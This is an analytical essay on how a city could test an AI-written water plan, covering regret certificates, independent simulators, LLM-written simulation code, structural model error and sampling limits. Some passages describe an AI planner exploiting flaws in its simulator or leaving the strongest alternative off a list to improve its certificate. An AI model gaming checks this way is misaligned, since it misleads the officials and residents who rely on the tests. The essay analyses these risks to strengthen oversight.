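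Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications to reflect society's view of acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. They rank specifications by how much safety each would provide, from no specification at all to a complete account of what people might want. The city's goals would fall in the middle, among handwritten rules for a limited set of properties. Such rules can be precise and still leave out something important. Ammann expects this problem to grow as AI takes over more of the checking, because trust then depends on the specifications and assumptions that people still have to audit.

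The first premise therefore holds quite well for familiar goals, such as reliable supply and affordable bills. It is weaker for harms that only an unfamiliar plan would cause, because few people would think to protect village wells, for example, until they had seen a plan that drains the aquifer. The city could set its main goals before it sees the plan, so that the planner cannot influence them, and add others after engineers, neighbors and separate AI critics have searched the plan for side effects. This would take time, since the Bureau of Reclamation needed several meetings on each resource even though people could understand the alternatives it was testing.

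### Language models as drafters of the test

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, could draft these parts from a description in plain English. ChatGPT first listed the problem's components, including decisions, uncertainties, objectives and the equations connecting them. It then described the problem from the viewpoints of two parties, combined both descriptions into a single model, and wrote that model as a Python program that standard exploratory modeling software could run. At each step, the researchers checked the result and asked for corrections until it was consistent with their own description.

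One case was the lake that Bartholomew and Kwakkel used, where a town's pollution can push the water past a point of no return. The other was an invented electricity market in which a wind-power company bids against four other producers and pays a penalty if it delivers less than it promised. Pei and colleagues ran the market case with a full description and with a brief one that left out many details, and repeated each version four times. The table shows the average number of corrections.

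| Step | Lake | Market, full description | Market, brief description |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the components | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Describe two viewpoints | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Combine them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the program | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

All the final programs passed their tests after about three to six corrections in total. When the random inflows were held constant, the lake programs gave exactly the same results as the standard version. *LLM-assisted initial problem conceptualization in decision-making under deep uncertainty* (Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2025) had reported similar results with ChatGPT-5 and slightly worse ones with other models.

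A city could easily miss errors like these. In one lake run, the program looked for an uncertain quantity in the list of constants, calculated the point of no return incorrectly and used the wrong formula for natural pollution. In the market, it failed to fully accept some bids when it should have. As Pei and colleagues point out, a program can run without crashing and still give wrong answers. They found these mistakes with tests that included a comparison with an existing program for the same problem, but a city building its first water model may have nothing to compare it with.

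When given the brief description, which is closer to what a council would start with, the language model at first identified none of the eight deeply uncertain quantities on the researchers' list. It identified all eight from the full description, which had named them. The researchers supplied what was missing, which they could do because they already knew the answer.

The study measured how faithfully the model reproduced a known problem, not how well it found what people had overlooked. In one run, the model's output included possible long-term shifts in some quantities the researchers had defined as constant. The researchers had it remove these shifts because they contradicted the description, though a real energy company might want to consider them. They also chose the Instant version over a slower "Thinking" version, partly because the slower one kept adding components that were not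 in the description. A city worried about overlooking uncertainties might prefer the slower version and have people sort through its additions.

Pei and colleagues recommend using language models to write a first draft that experts then check and finish. The results support this on small problems. Neither case involved a planner that stood to gain from a model that made its plan look good, so the study provides no evidence on whether the planner itself could safely write the draft.

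### What a regret certificate shows

Mishra's software goes a step further and attaches a number to its recommendation. When a language model turns a description into an optimization problem, it has to invent figures, such as how much a price rise will reduce demand. Mishra gives each invented figure a range of uncertainty, draws many sets of figures from those ranges, and compares the same list of plans under every set. Some draws also change the form of the equations. The certificate is a limit on the plan's average regret R, meaning how far it falls short of the best plan on the list:

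R = (1 − ρ) · g ≤ (1 − ρ) · B

Here ρ is the share of draws in which the plan is the best on the list, g is its average shortfall in the other draws, and B is its largest possible shortfall. Suppose the AI system's water plan is the best of 20 plans in 80 percent of draws. In the rest, it falls short by $30 million on average and never by more than $200 million. Its average regret is 0.2 × 30 = $6 million, and the certificate caps it at 0.2 × 200 = $40 million. With 200 independent draws, the estimate of ρ has a less than 4 percent chance of being off by ten percentage points or more.

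The mathematics is sound, but the guarantee compares the plan only with others on the list. If all 20 would leave the city without water in a long drought, the best of them has no regret in that drought. A planner that supplies the list can improve its certificate by leaving out the strongest alternative. The result also depends on the probabilities used for the draws, which people do not agree on under deep uncertainty. And an average of $6 million is little guide to how bad the worst year would be for residents.

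Mishra's software scores each plan it recommends by how often the plan is permissible and no other plan dominates it. Most of these scores are between 0.95 and 1, but with several objectives, many plans can pass that test at once. The theorem requires a different measure, the share of draws in which a plan is the best choice or ties for best, which was 0.24 in Mishra's numerical check. A score of 0.97 therefore does not mean that the plan's average regret is at most 3 percent of its largest possible shortfall.

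Mishra tested the underlying approach on ways to increase cancer screening. Separate trials had measured the effects of mailed test kits, text reminders and personal help, but not of combinations. A simple plan, based on the assumption that the effects add up, used all three. In 800 simulated worlds where the effects overlapped, the robust choice's regret was about 2 percent of the simple plan's. But Mishra's draws already included the possibility that combinations would have diminishing returns. The test therefore shows the benefit of allowing for a suspected error, which is easier than protecting against one that nobody has thought of.

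A second test used 41,188 records of telephone marketing by a Portuguese bank. On randomly held-out records, the robust rule for choosing how to contact customers had a success rate of 15.2 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for a rule based on best estimates and 11.4 percent for the bank's actual practice. When Mishra fitted the robust rule to earlier records and tested it on later ones, its success rate was 21.4 percent, lower than the 24.7 percent for the bank's practice. Success rates had roughly tripled over the period, and the assumed range of uncertainty did not cover the change.

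The certificate can also mislead when an early decision changes how well later ones work. In a simulated two-stage problem where this link was strong, multiplying the stages' separate scores gave a robustness of about 0.96, but the chance that the whole sequence was the best available was close to zero. The water plan has such a link because heavy pumping in the first decade could compact the aquifer, leaving less room to store water in the second.

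## Where trustworthy simulators would come from

The simulator in a robustness test has to be accurate enough for the decision and independent of the planner. A city reviewing an AI system's water plan could use a model its utility has relied on for years, train a new one on past records, ask a language model to write one, or have language models play residents and farmers. People would have different reasons to trust each of these.

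### Models that rivals share

The Bureau of Reclamation wrote the Colorado River Simulation System (CRSS) in Fortran in the early 1970s. The model, which calculated the reservoir levels in the 2026 impact statement, grew to tens of thousands of lines of code, according to a history published by Tudor Rose. In the mid-1990s the bureau rebuilt it in RiverWare, a modeling package from the University of Colorado, partly to give outside parties access. *CRSS Overview* (2015), a presentation from WRRC, a University of Arizona research center, describes a model of 12 reservoirs and more than 500 water users. Parties with a stake in the river run it themselves through a joint working group, and negotiators from the US and Mexico have also used it.

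People trust CRSS largely because so many opponents have had the chance to look for its faults. Analysts in Arizona and Utah, for example, each have good reason to look for errors that favor the other state. The Colorado Water Conservation Board (CWCB 2009) wrote of its own state models that competing interests rarely endorse a model completely but often agree that it is the best tool available for a particular purpose. That limited agreement is enough for many robustness tests, because a party that accepts the simulator beforehand cannot easily dismiss an unwelcome result.

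The Arizona presentation recommends CRSS mainly for comparisons, in which analysts hold most inputs constant and look at the difference between runs. If the model underestimated evaporation from Lake Powell, the error would affect every plan, so their ranking would probably stay the same. But the lake would fall below 3,500 feet in more futures than the model predicted. A very unusual plan's rank might also change, because that plan could depend on parts of the model that the others barely use.

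Long use does not make a model's projections accurate, either. In *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) point out that solar power was largely absent from energy models' projections around 2000 and is now central to planning. They want modelers to justify a result with an explanation that people can test outside the model. For example, if a simulator shows that higher prices prevent water shortages during droughts because households water their gardens less, the utility can check its meter readings to see whether households used less water after earlier price rises.

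Most cities have no model with CRSS's history. Even a good existing model may lack some of the plan's levers, such as monthly price changes or contracts with farmers, and someone would have to write those parts.

### Models that learn from records

A learned model finds patterns in past data instead of calculating from equations that people wrote down. Learned weather models are the best-tested examples, since researchers can compare their forecasts with what happened. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three of them, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on local records set in 2020. The test covered about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, counting each map cell and time separately. The AI models were mostly more accurate than the leading European physics-based model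 on ordinary weather. On the records, the physics-based model was more accurate at almost all forecast lengths, and the AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) disputes the comparison. The three AI models each give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes, so they understate extremes even when they capture the odds correctly. The paper instead compares systems that issue many forecasts for the same day. In 2022, between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast from the European physics-based system. The figure was 9 to 17 percent for one AI system and 11 to 21 percent for another. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based system's figure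 to 9 to 16 percent, but the AI systems still scored better on broader measures of how well they predicted extremes.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found a similar advantage for four AI systems on heat and cold, but mixed results on wind. Only 28 of their heat observations were far beyond the old record, and some rankings changed when they used a different dataset as the true weather. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI system located about 90 percent of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 more accurately than the physics-based one, but tended to underestimate their peak winds.

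These results weaken the claim that learned models fail as soon as conditions exceed the local record. But weather that is unprecedented in one place may resemble weather that the training data contain from somewhere else. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by training 25 copies of one AI weather model on five versions of the same data. The copies trained without any strong cyclones predicted everyday weather as well as the others, but when tested on 20 storms of the strongest category, they predicted much weaker ones. Copies that lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean region did considerably better in that region, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. A city might therefore train a drought model on other cities' severe droughts, but should not expect a model trained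 only on mild droughts to predict severe ones.

All these studies tested forecasts a few days ahead, but a simulator for testing plans has to predict what happens when people change something. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, describe a failure of this kind in a fast learned model that their group had trained to imitate a physics-based climate model. When researchers warmed the sea surface by 4°C and left carbon dioxide unchanged, the learned model predicted that the land would cool. It could not separate the effects of warm seas and high carbon dioxide because the two had always occurred together in its training data.

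Clark and colleagues solved the problem by running the physics-based model nine more times, for five years each, with the two factors varying independently. A new version of the learned model, trained partly on these runs, matched the physics-based model's response to the warmer sea with a typical error of 0.22°C. The learned model is roughly 100 times faster, which makes large ensembles practical, but it also reproduces the physics-based model's errors, and the group needed the physics-based model to find and fix the fault.

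Other faults may go unnoticed unless someone tests for them. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) reports that these emulators match hot extremes but lose some of the lingering influence of land conditions, which could matter in a long drought.

The city's records probably contain similar problems. If the utility has raised prices only during droughts, when it also banned garden watering, a model trained on those records cannot separate the effect of higher prices on water use from the effect of the ban. The AI system's plan changes prices every month without a ban, so predicting its results requires an estimate of the effect of prices alone.

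### Programs that language models write

A program written from stated rules can avoid that confusion, because the rules specify what each change does. Pei and colleagues showed that language models can draft such programs, and the usual check is whether a program reproduces past events. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable that check is. Two Claude models wrote 62 programs that simulate loan applications, a pharmacy, a factory and a computer cluster. The researchers then used the programs to predict what would happen if, for example, a worker were absent for a morning, and compared the predictions with those of carefully checked reference programs.

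| Check before accepting an answer | Questions answered (percent) | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Only the checks built into the program-writing tools | 90.0 | 277 |
| The program also reproduces recorded history exactly | 85.1 | 207 |
| The answer matches one that a language model gives from reading the rules | 66.7 | 33 |
| Tests aimed at the kind of change in the question | 80.1 | 5 |

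One program reproduced every recorded loan application perfectly. In the records, each applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form, and the program always assumed one day, regardless of its input. When the researchers asked what would happen if an applicant finished in a second, the time it predicted was a day too late. Most of the wrong answers, 195 of 277, had a similar cause. They followed a change in the share of cases taking each route through the process, which had never varied in the records.

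Only 4.4 percent of answers were wrong, and the error rate depended heavily on how people used the models. One program-writing tool accounted for 243 of the wrong answers. The 16 programs that the models wrote as ordinary coding agents gave no wrong answers. Language models can therefore write accurate simulators of processes whose rules are fully written down.

They did much worse when the rules changed. After the researchers added one worker to one team, 47 percent of the answers were wrong. Every program also failed to reproduce the records made under the new rule, so checking the programs against those records would have revealed the problem. A city testing a new plan has no such records, because nobody has yet operated its reservoirs that way.

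Physical simulations can fail less visibly. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 220 requests for simulations of heat, flow and similar processes. Of the simulations that ran, 41 to 60 percent, depending on the language model, solved a different problem from the one requested. In a subset that they solved in full, 56 of 63 faulty simulations gave results that differed from the expert's by more than 1 percent, compared with 6 of 48 that passed every check. A newer model, GPT-6 Sol, produced faults in 68 percent of its working simulations. These figures come from single attempts without feedback, and GPT-6 Sol had its reasoning mode switched off, so they probably understate what a language model can do when it tests and revises its work.

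Retries do not guarantee success, however. In *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model* (2026), a model had up to five attempts per run to fix its errors, and its simulation matched the reference in 21 of 50 runs. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) tested eight models on molecular simulations and found that reliability fell sharply as the task became more complex.

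### Simulated people

The water plan also depends on whether farmers sell water and how households respond to prices. Equations and written rules can't be used to determine either, so some researchers use language models to simulate people. The Twin-2K-500 dataset contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions each, which can be used to build "digital twins" of them.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that giving a language model more detail about a person does not necessarily make it answer as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) explains that good average results can mislead. Researchers can use real answers to correct a digital twin's average error, but this correction cannot add information about individuals that the twin's predictions lack.

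Errors about individuals may matter little to a city that only needs to know how much water farmers will sell in total. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language models with people in an experiment where each participant repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbors. The best model was promising, but how closely it resembled people depended on whether the researchers looked at individuals or at the group. The study concludes that such simulations cannot yet replace experiments with people, and it covers only one experiment.

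There is also evidence that language models fail to simulate people in simple strategic situations. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) lists a 2025 comparison that used the "11–20 game", in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other also wins a bonus. The models' choices differed significantly from people's. Farmers face a harder version of this problem, with their livelihoods at stake, when they decide whether to sell now or wait for a higher price.

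Simulated farmers are more useful for suggesting behavior than for predicting it. If some form a cartel, for example, the reviewers can add that behavior to the ensemble.

### Why independence matters

Suppose each of two simulators has a 10 percent chance of overestimating how fast the aquifer refills. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 1 percent chance that both will do so. If the teams that built them relied on the same faulty well records, that chance could be close to 10 percent, and the second simulator would add almost no protection.

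This risk remains even when separate teams build the models. Different teams built GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, but Zhang and colleagues found that the three tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same historical data. A planner and a simulator built on similar language models could also share errors.

A further danger arises when the same model writes both a simulation and the description used to check it. Song and colleagues observed this when they had language models repair their own simulations. Each model first wrote down its interpretation of the request, and a separate program then listed where the simulation departed from that description. When the description was wrong, the model sometimes changed correct code to match it. Such lists reliably helped when an expert had written the description.

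Even a simulator from an independent team is vulnerable if the planner can search for plans that score well in it. In the early 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims used simulated evolution to design virtual creatures that swim, selecting them for speed. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, and its errors built up when body parts moved very fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small parts rapidly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Joel Lehman and colleagues recount the case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

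A water model could contain a similar flaw. If it slightly overestimates how much the aquifer recovers each time the pumps stop, a human engineer's plan might benefit very little, but a search through millions of plans could favor one that switches the pumps on and off every hour. Planners already search this way. A RiverWare (2023) presentation describes how the Bureau of Reclamation was linking CRSS to an evolutionary algorithm to generate and test thousands of operating policies. People can check a few promising policies for implausible tricks, but a rule with several hundred conditions is harder to check. The planner therefore needs one simulator to design with, and the reviewers need another that the planner has never been able to run.

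### What the checks cost

Having a separate team build a rival model is the most direct protection, but it can nearly double the cost of modeling. The teams should also use different data where they can. A second model is cheapest to build where the rules are clear. To check their reference answers on loans and the pharmacy, Abdul-Muumin and colleagues had a second program written from the specification alone, and both programs gave the same answers to all 240 test questions. Two models of an aquifer will rarely match so closely, and engineers have to work out which one is wrong.

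Tests on past events require fewer resources. A city can set up its simulator without the records of its worst drought, then check whether it reproduces that drought, much as Sun and colleagues withheld the strongest cyclones. But good records of severe droughts are scarce, and the test covers only changes that have already happened. The targeted tests in the table partly address these limits by changing one input at a time and checking that the output responds as the rules require. They needed about one and a half extra runs per question, but someone had to write a test for each kind of change, and they rejected 7 percent of the correct answers.

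With two simulators, an algorithm can search for the plans and futures where their predictions differ most. Suppose one predicts that five years of heavy pumping will lower the water table by 4 meters and the other predicts 15. The city then knows where to drill a test well. The search may take thousands of runs, and specialists have to examine each large difference, including many that turn out not to affect the decision.

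The city can also try parts of the plan in reality. It could charge the new prices in one district for a summer, pump hard from one well field for a few months, or sign trial contracts with a dozen farmers. These pilots take a season or more and place some of the burden on the households and farmers involved. The city would learn more about local behavior from them than from a simulated population, but no pilot can show whether farmers will still sell in the eighth year of a drought, when every city in the region wants their water. The reviewers can study that question only with their simulators, whose results may agree because the simulators share an error.

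## Errors in the model itself and futures nobody imagined

Testing a plan in more futures protects against wrong numbers in a simulator, but not against wrong equations. The city's engineers don't know exactly how fast the aquifer refills, so they can try many rates. But suppose the simulator assumes that wells yield a little less each time the water table drops, when they actually fail suddenly once it sinks below a layer of gravel. Trying more refill rates won't correct that mistake. Every available simulator may also leave out something important, such as a pollutant nobody has thought to look for in the groundwater.

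Cai (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a review of the models economists use to compare climate policies. A parameter is a number in an equation, a scenario is a projected path for something like population, and structure is the choice of equations. Analysts can easily vary parameters and scenarios because both are inputs, but to vary the structure they have to write another equation.

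### A plan that passes every test

A climate-economy model needs an equation for the share of economic output, L, that the world loses at a given warming, T. DICE, a widely used model by the economist William Nordhaus, has a curve that in simplified form is:

L = 1 − 1 / (1 + aT²)

Suppose warming could reach anywhere from 2°C to 6°C under a government's plan, and the government's goal is to lose no more than 20 percent of output. The analysts are unsure of the value of a, so they try values that give a loss of 1 to 5 percent at 3°C. The table shows the percentage of output lost.

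| Damage equation | 3°C | 4°C | 5°C | 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE curve, lowest a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| DICE curve, highest a | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Steeper curve | 3 | 8 | 24 | 50 |

With the DICE curve, the loss never exceeds 17 percent, so the plan meets its goal in every future, whether the analysts run a thousand or a million, and scenario discovery has no failures to work with. But Cai recounts that the economist Martin Weitzman thought this kind of curve gave implausibly low damage at high temperatures. He suggested adding a term with a high exponent, so that the world loses half its output at 6°C. The last row of the table adds a seventh-power term, and the plan then fails whenever warming exceeds about 4.8°C. Up to 4°C, the steeper curve's losses lie inside the range already tested, so the analysts could not tell from losses at lower temperatures that the range was too narrow.

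The remedy is to treat the choice of equation as another uncertainty and test the plan with both curves, just as the coastal town could test its plan under two explanations of how its wall might fail. This works only if someone has proposed the second curve.

### A hundred climate-economy models

Rennels and colleagues applied this remedy by building 100 models from five projections of population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two equations for the cost of cutting emissions, and five for climate damage. They varied the parameters within each model but averaged over them, so they treated only the differences in structure as deep uncertainty.

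The path with the smallest maximum regret ends emissions by 2050, sooner than about 80 percent of the candidate paths. Its peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 models and is 2.6°C in the highest of them. The highest peak across all the candidate paths is 5°C.

The result depends heavily on one damage equation. Four of the five equations reduce output only in the year when the damage occurs. The fifth, which Burke, Hsiang and Miguel published in 2015, lets warming slow economic growth, so the losses build up over time. The highest regrets mostly occur when a path cuts emissions slowly and this equation is right. It appears in only 20 of the 100 models, but judging each path by its largest regret gives those 20 a great deal of influence.

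When Rennels and colleagues extended that equation to 2300, it projected gains of up to thousands of times baseline output for cold countries such as Mongolia and Iceland, so they capped the gains at 500 percent. Fast cuts were still the most robust choice when they discounted the future more heavily.

The study is much stronger evidence for fast cuts than any number of runs of a single model. But its 100 models sample what economists have published, which may differ from the range of what could be true. Both cost equations come from the 2016 version of DICE and differ only in whether the world can start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits after 2050 or only after 2100. If political resistance makes cuts far more expensive than DICE allows, all 100 models understate the cost. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller set would include climate tipping points and the social and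 political obstacles to cutting emissions. They also fixed every path in advance, so none responds to what people learn along the way.

### Can a tiny error ruin a long forecast?

The two damage curves differ enormously at 6°C. A group of researchers associated with the London School of Economics argues that even a difference too small to notice can make a model useless for forecasting. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate this with an imaginary fish pond. Let r be the fish population as a share of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that it changes each week according to this equation:

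rₜ₊₁ = 4rₜ(1 − rₜ)

The true law is a blend, nine parts of this equation to one part of a slightly different curve:

rₜ₊₁ = 0.9 · 4rₜ(1 − rₜ) + 0.1 · (16/5) · rₜ(1 − 2rₜ² + rₜ³)

From the same starting point, the two equations never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. Frigg and colleagues ran both from the same 1,024 starting values, which represented uncertainty about the current number of fish. The two spreads of results overlapped well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. The researchers repeated this for 2,048 sets of starting values. After eight weeks, the forecaster's probabilities were in line with the true ones for only about a quarter of the sets. For almost half, they were as far off as they had been for the first set.

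Even the four-week forecasts were bad enough to bankrupt a casino that relied on them. The forecaster opens a casino that takes bets on the fish population four weeks ahead, at odds based on the model. Nine gamblers who know no more than the casino does bet by simple fixed rules, and seven of them multiply their money at least tenfold. In repeated trials, most casinos, each starting with £1 million, went bankrupt within a few rounds, and the last closed after 40 rounds.

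Researchers call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny error in the starting conditions grows into a large one. Forecasters can allow for the butterfly effect by running a model from many starting points. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, argue that running many different models does not allow for errors in the equations in the same way. The starting conditions are a limited list of numbers, each with a known range of error, but there are infinitely many possible equations and no obvious way to decide how much weight to give each. Frigg and colleagues add that the set of "all models" of a system may not even be mathematically definable.

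In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) reply that the mathematics is much weaker than the analogy suggests. The argument they are answering relies on results about structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if all sufficiently similar equations produce the same overall pattern of behavior. A single exception is enough to break that condition, even if all the other similar equations behave almost identically. The results also do not show how large an error will become or how quickly it will grow. The solar system is not structurally stable, yet astronomers predict its motion extremely well. The definition does not even cover the pond equation, because two different populations in one week can lead to the same population in the next.

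Nabergall and colleagues accept that small differences between models sometimes matter. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, a European weather model correctly predicted that it would come ashore there, while an American model predicted that it would head out to sea. But climate scientists find that most small changes to their models make little difference, so Nabergall and colleagues want people to judge each case on its evidence. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the criticisms and maintain that structural error limits probability forecasts in principle when a model is structurally unstable.

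Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, thinks both sides are focusing on the wrong property. The solar system is chaotic, but small errors in its starting conditions take about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, too slowly to affect eclipse predictions. A conclusion can also be fragile without any chaos. Seventeenth-century astronomers could hardly tell whether the sun was at one focus of a planet's elliptical orbit or at its center, yet gravity would weaken with the square of distance in the first case and grow stronger with distance in the second.

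For Dethier, the important question is whether a conclusion would hold under other assumptions that the evidence leaves plausible. This is the most useful standard for a planner because it applies to one conclusion at a time. The government's climate plan doesn't meet it, because a plausible change to the damage curve turns the plan from a success into a failure. The pond example shows that a tiny error can ruin a forecast, but it doesn't show how often that happens in models of rivers or economies.

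### Exploration without forecasts

This argument applies less to robustness tests than to forecasts. Frigg and colleagues object to using a model to calculate the probability that a system will be in a particular state at a particular time. They accept that models can provide insight and that people can learn to trust some general features of a system's behavior. An analyst who does not treat the share of failures as a probability already avoids the casino's mistake.

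But exploratory use does not escape the problem entirely. If the equations are wrong, a run shows only what would happen in the simulator.

How much this matters depends partly on the performance goal. In the pond, the two equations give completely different results for week 8, but by weeks 16 and 32 their spreads look similar again. Both equations might therefore give the same result for a goal about how often fish are scarce over several years, but they would give different results for a goal about week 8. Frigg and colleagues warn against relying on this elsewhere, especially in systems like the climate that do not settle into a stable long-run pattern. Even so, the city would be wiser to set goals for the number of shortages over 30 years than for the reservoir level in a particular summer.

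The effect of a small model error also depends on the system. A reservoir's level depends mainly on how much water enters and leaves, so a small error in evaporation usually adds up gradually instead of growing rapidly as in the pond. Small errors are more dangerous near a threshold. In the shallow lake that Bartholomew and Kwakkel studied, a slight mistake about where the point of no return lies could make a ruinous plan look safe.

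### Explanations that people can check

Elder and colleagues argue that analysts can never explore all the uncertainty in something as complicated as an energy system. If 250 independent quantities each follow a bell curve, there is about an even chance that at least one will fall more than three standard deviations from its average, although each has less than a 0.3 percent chance of doing so. Leaving a quantity out of the model does not remove the uncertainty about it, but adding it makes the model slower to run and harder to interpret, which leaves less time for exploring.

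This is why they prefer testable explanations, which they call diagnostic insights, to projections. One of their examples is a policy that protects wind power investors from risk. A projection might be that the policy will increase wind capacity by 20 to 50 percent. The diagnostic insight is that lower risk reduces interest rates, which makes wind farms cheaper to finance. This explanation may still hold even if the projection is wrong.

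The city could ask for the same kind of explanation when its AI-written plan passes a test. The engineers may never understand all of the several hundred conditions in the operating rule, but they might find that the plan survives long droughts because it always keeps two years' supply in the aquifer. A hydrologist could then check whether the aquifer can hold that much and whether the pumps could recover it. If nobody can find an explanation, the simulator's results are the only evidence that the plan works.

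### Adding shocks

An ensemble may also be too orderly, with every trend continuing smoothly for 30 years. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, adds disruptions to a method called cross-impact balance. Experts list the main factors in a system, give each a few possible states, and score how strongly each state encourages or discourages the states of the other factors. For the city, they might score "severe drought" as strongly encouraging "high food prices", and "high food prices" as discouraging "farmers sell water". A program adds up the scores and moves factors to their best-supported states until nothing changes or the pattern starts to repeat. It does this for each period to build a path.

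Ross defines four types of run:

- a single period has an unusually strong disturbance
- a different table of scores, representing another kind of world, applies throughout, with shocks to match
- the scores themselves are uncertain, and the uncertainty can widen over time
- only ordinary random disturbances occur, as a baseline

Keeping these apart helps people see why outcomes differ, which a single band around a central projection cannot show. The city may need an emergency reserve if the water plan fails only after a one-off shock, but a reserve will only delay failure if the plan fails whenever farmers distrust the city.

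Ross illustrates the method on a path for cutting carbon emissions, using data from AI-simulated expert panels. Ross describes the method as structured expert judgment, useful for stress tests but not validated as a forecast, and warns against using differences between run types to measure the effect of any one cause, because each type combines several mechanisms. The shocks can produce unexpected combinations, but only of factors already in the table.

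### What nobody thought to include

Thompson and Smith use the term "Big Surprise" for an important event that a model cannot produce. The ozone hole was one example. Nabergall and colleagues explain that it resulted from chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds in the presence of CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. A model without those reactions could not have produced the hole, whatever its starting conditions.

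People can partly prepare for such surprises, most directly by bringing in critics who know the system from a different angle, as when a reviewer who grew up on a farm doubted that farmers would sell water in a severe drought. The city could also hire two separate teams of critics to estimate how many failures remain unfound. Suppose each team finds 20 ways the plan could fail, and 16 are on both lists. The second team found 80 percent of the first team's list, so if it also found 80 percent of all possible failures, there are 25 in total and only one is missing. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. But the calculation assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. If there are ten more that neither team could imagine, the lists and the estimate will be the same.

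Past surprises give a rough idea of how far to distrust a model. Models used by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, produced a range that should have had a 90 percent chance of containing the global temperature in 2100. According to Thompson and Smith, the panel's experts allowed for errors in the models and put the chance at only about two in three. The city could likewise check how often water plans from the 1990s left out the event that turned out to be decisive, though this wouldn't reveal what its planners have overlooked this time.

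Wide margins can help against surprises nobody predicted. In the pond casino, Frigg and colleagues tried limiting the payouts by setting a minimum probability for every event. With a minimum of 5 percent, two of the nine gamblers still made money, and with 20 percent none did. However, they could find a sufficient margin only because they knew the true equation. A margin also protects against only certain kinds of trouble. An extra year of stored water helps in an unexpectedly long drought, but not if the water is contaminated.

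The city can also prefer steps it can undo, such as leasing pumps before buying them. This protects against many unforeseen problems if people notice them in time. But a step may be less reversible than it looks. If pumping compacts an aquifer, for example, canceling the pumping contract will not restore it.

None of these measures can show that an ensemble is complete. Proving that would require comparing the tested futures with a list of everything that could happen. The only lists available are ones that people or AI systems have written, and comparing against them cannot reveal a future that all of them omit.

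Passing the test therefore means only that, according to the simulators used, the plan meets its stated goals under the assumptions that someone thought to include. If the city's plan succeeds in all 1,000 futures, the engineers can report that result to the council, but they cannot turn it into a probability that the plan will work or conclude that any remaining dangers are small. They should report the score with a list of the equations and assumptions that were the same in every run, because the test provides no evidence about what happens if those are wrong.

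## Rare disasters and the limits of a finite set of futures

Even with the right equations, a simulator reveals a disaster only if someone runs it in a future where the disaster happens. The city's simulator might correctly calculate what a twelve-year drought does to the reservoirs, but if none of the 1,000 futures contains such a drought, the water plan will pass anyway. The third premise of the argument for testing AI-written plans is that the ensemble contains the futures that would ruin the plan. The engineers who write an ordinary plan can usually say what worries them about it, so reviewers know where to look. But a rule with several hundred conditions may fail only when a few unusual events happen in a particular order, and nobody may be able to guess that sequence.

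### What 400 successes would prove

Suppose everyone agrees on how likely each future is, and a program draws futures at random from that distribution. If a plan would fail in a share p of all possible futures, the chance that n draws reveal no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a disaster occurs in one future in 1,000, a random sample of 400 futures has about a 67 percent chance (0.999⁴⁰⁰) of not including it. The city would need to sample about 3,000 futures for a 95 percent chance of including the disaster at least once.

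The same formula shows what a clean result is worth. If the plan succeeds in all 400 futures, analysts can look for the highest failure rate that would still produce such a result 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.0075

If a plan succeeds in all 400 randomly drawn futures, planners can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails in less than 0.75 percent of futures. This limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of futures tested. It applies only if the plan was fixed before the draw, not tuned on the same futures. A failure rate of 0.75 percent, or about 1 in 133, is high for an event that would leave a million people without water. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

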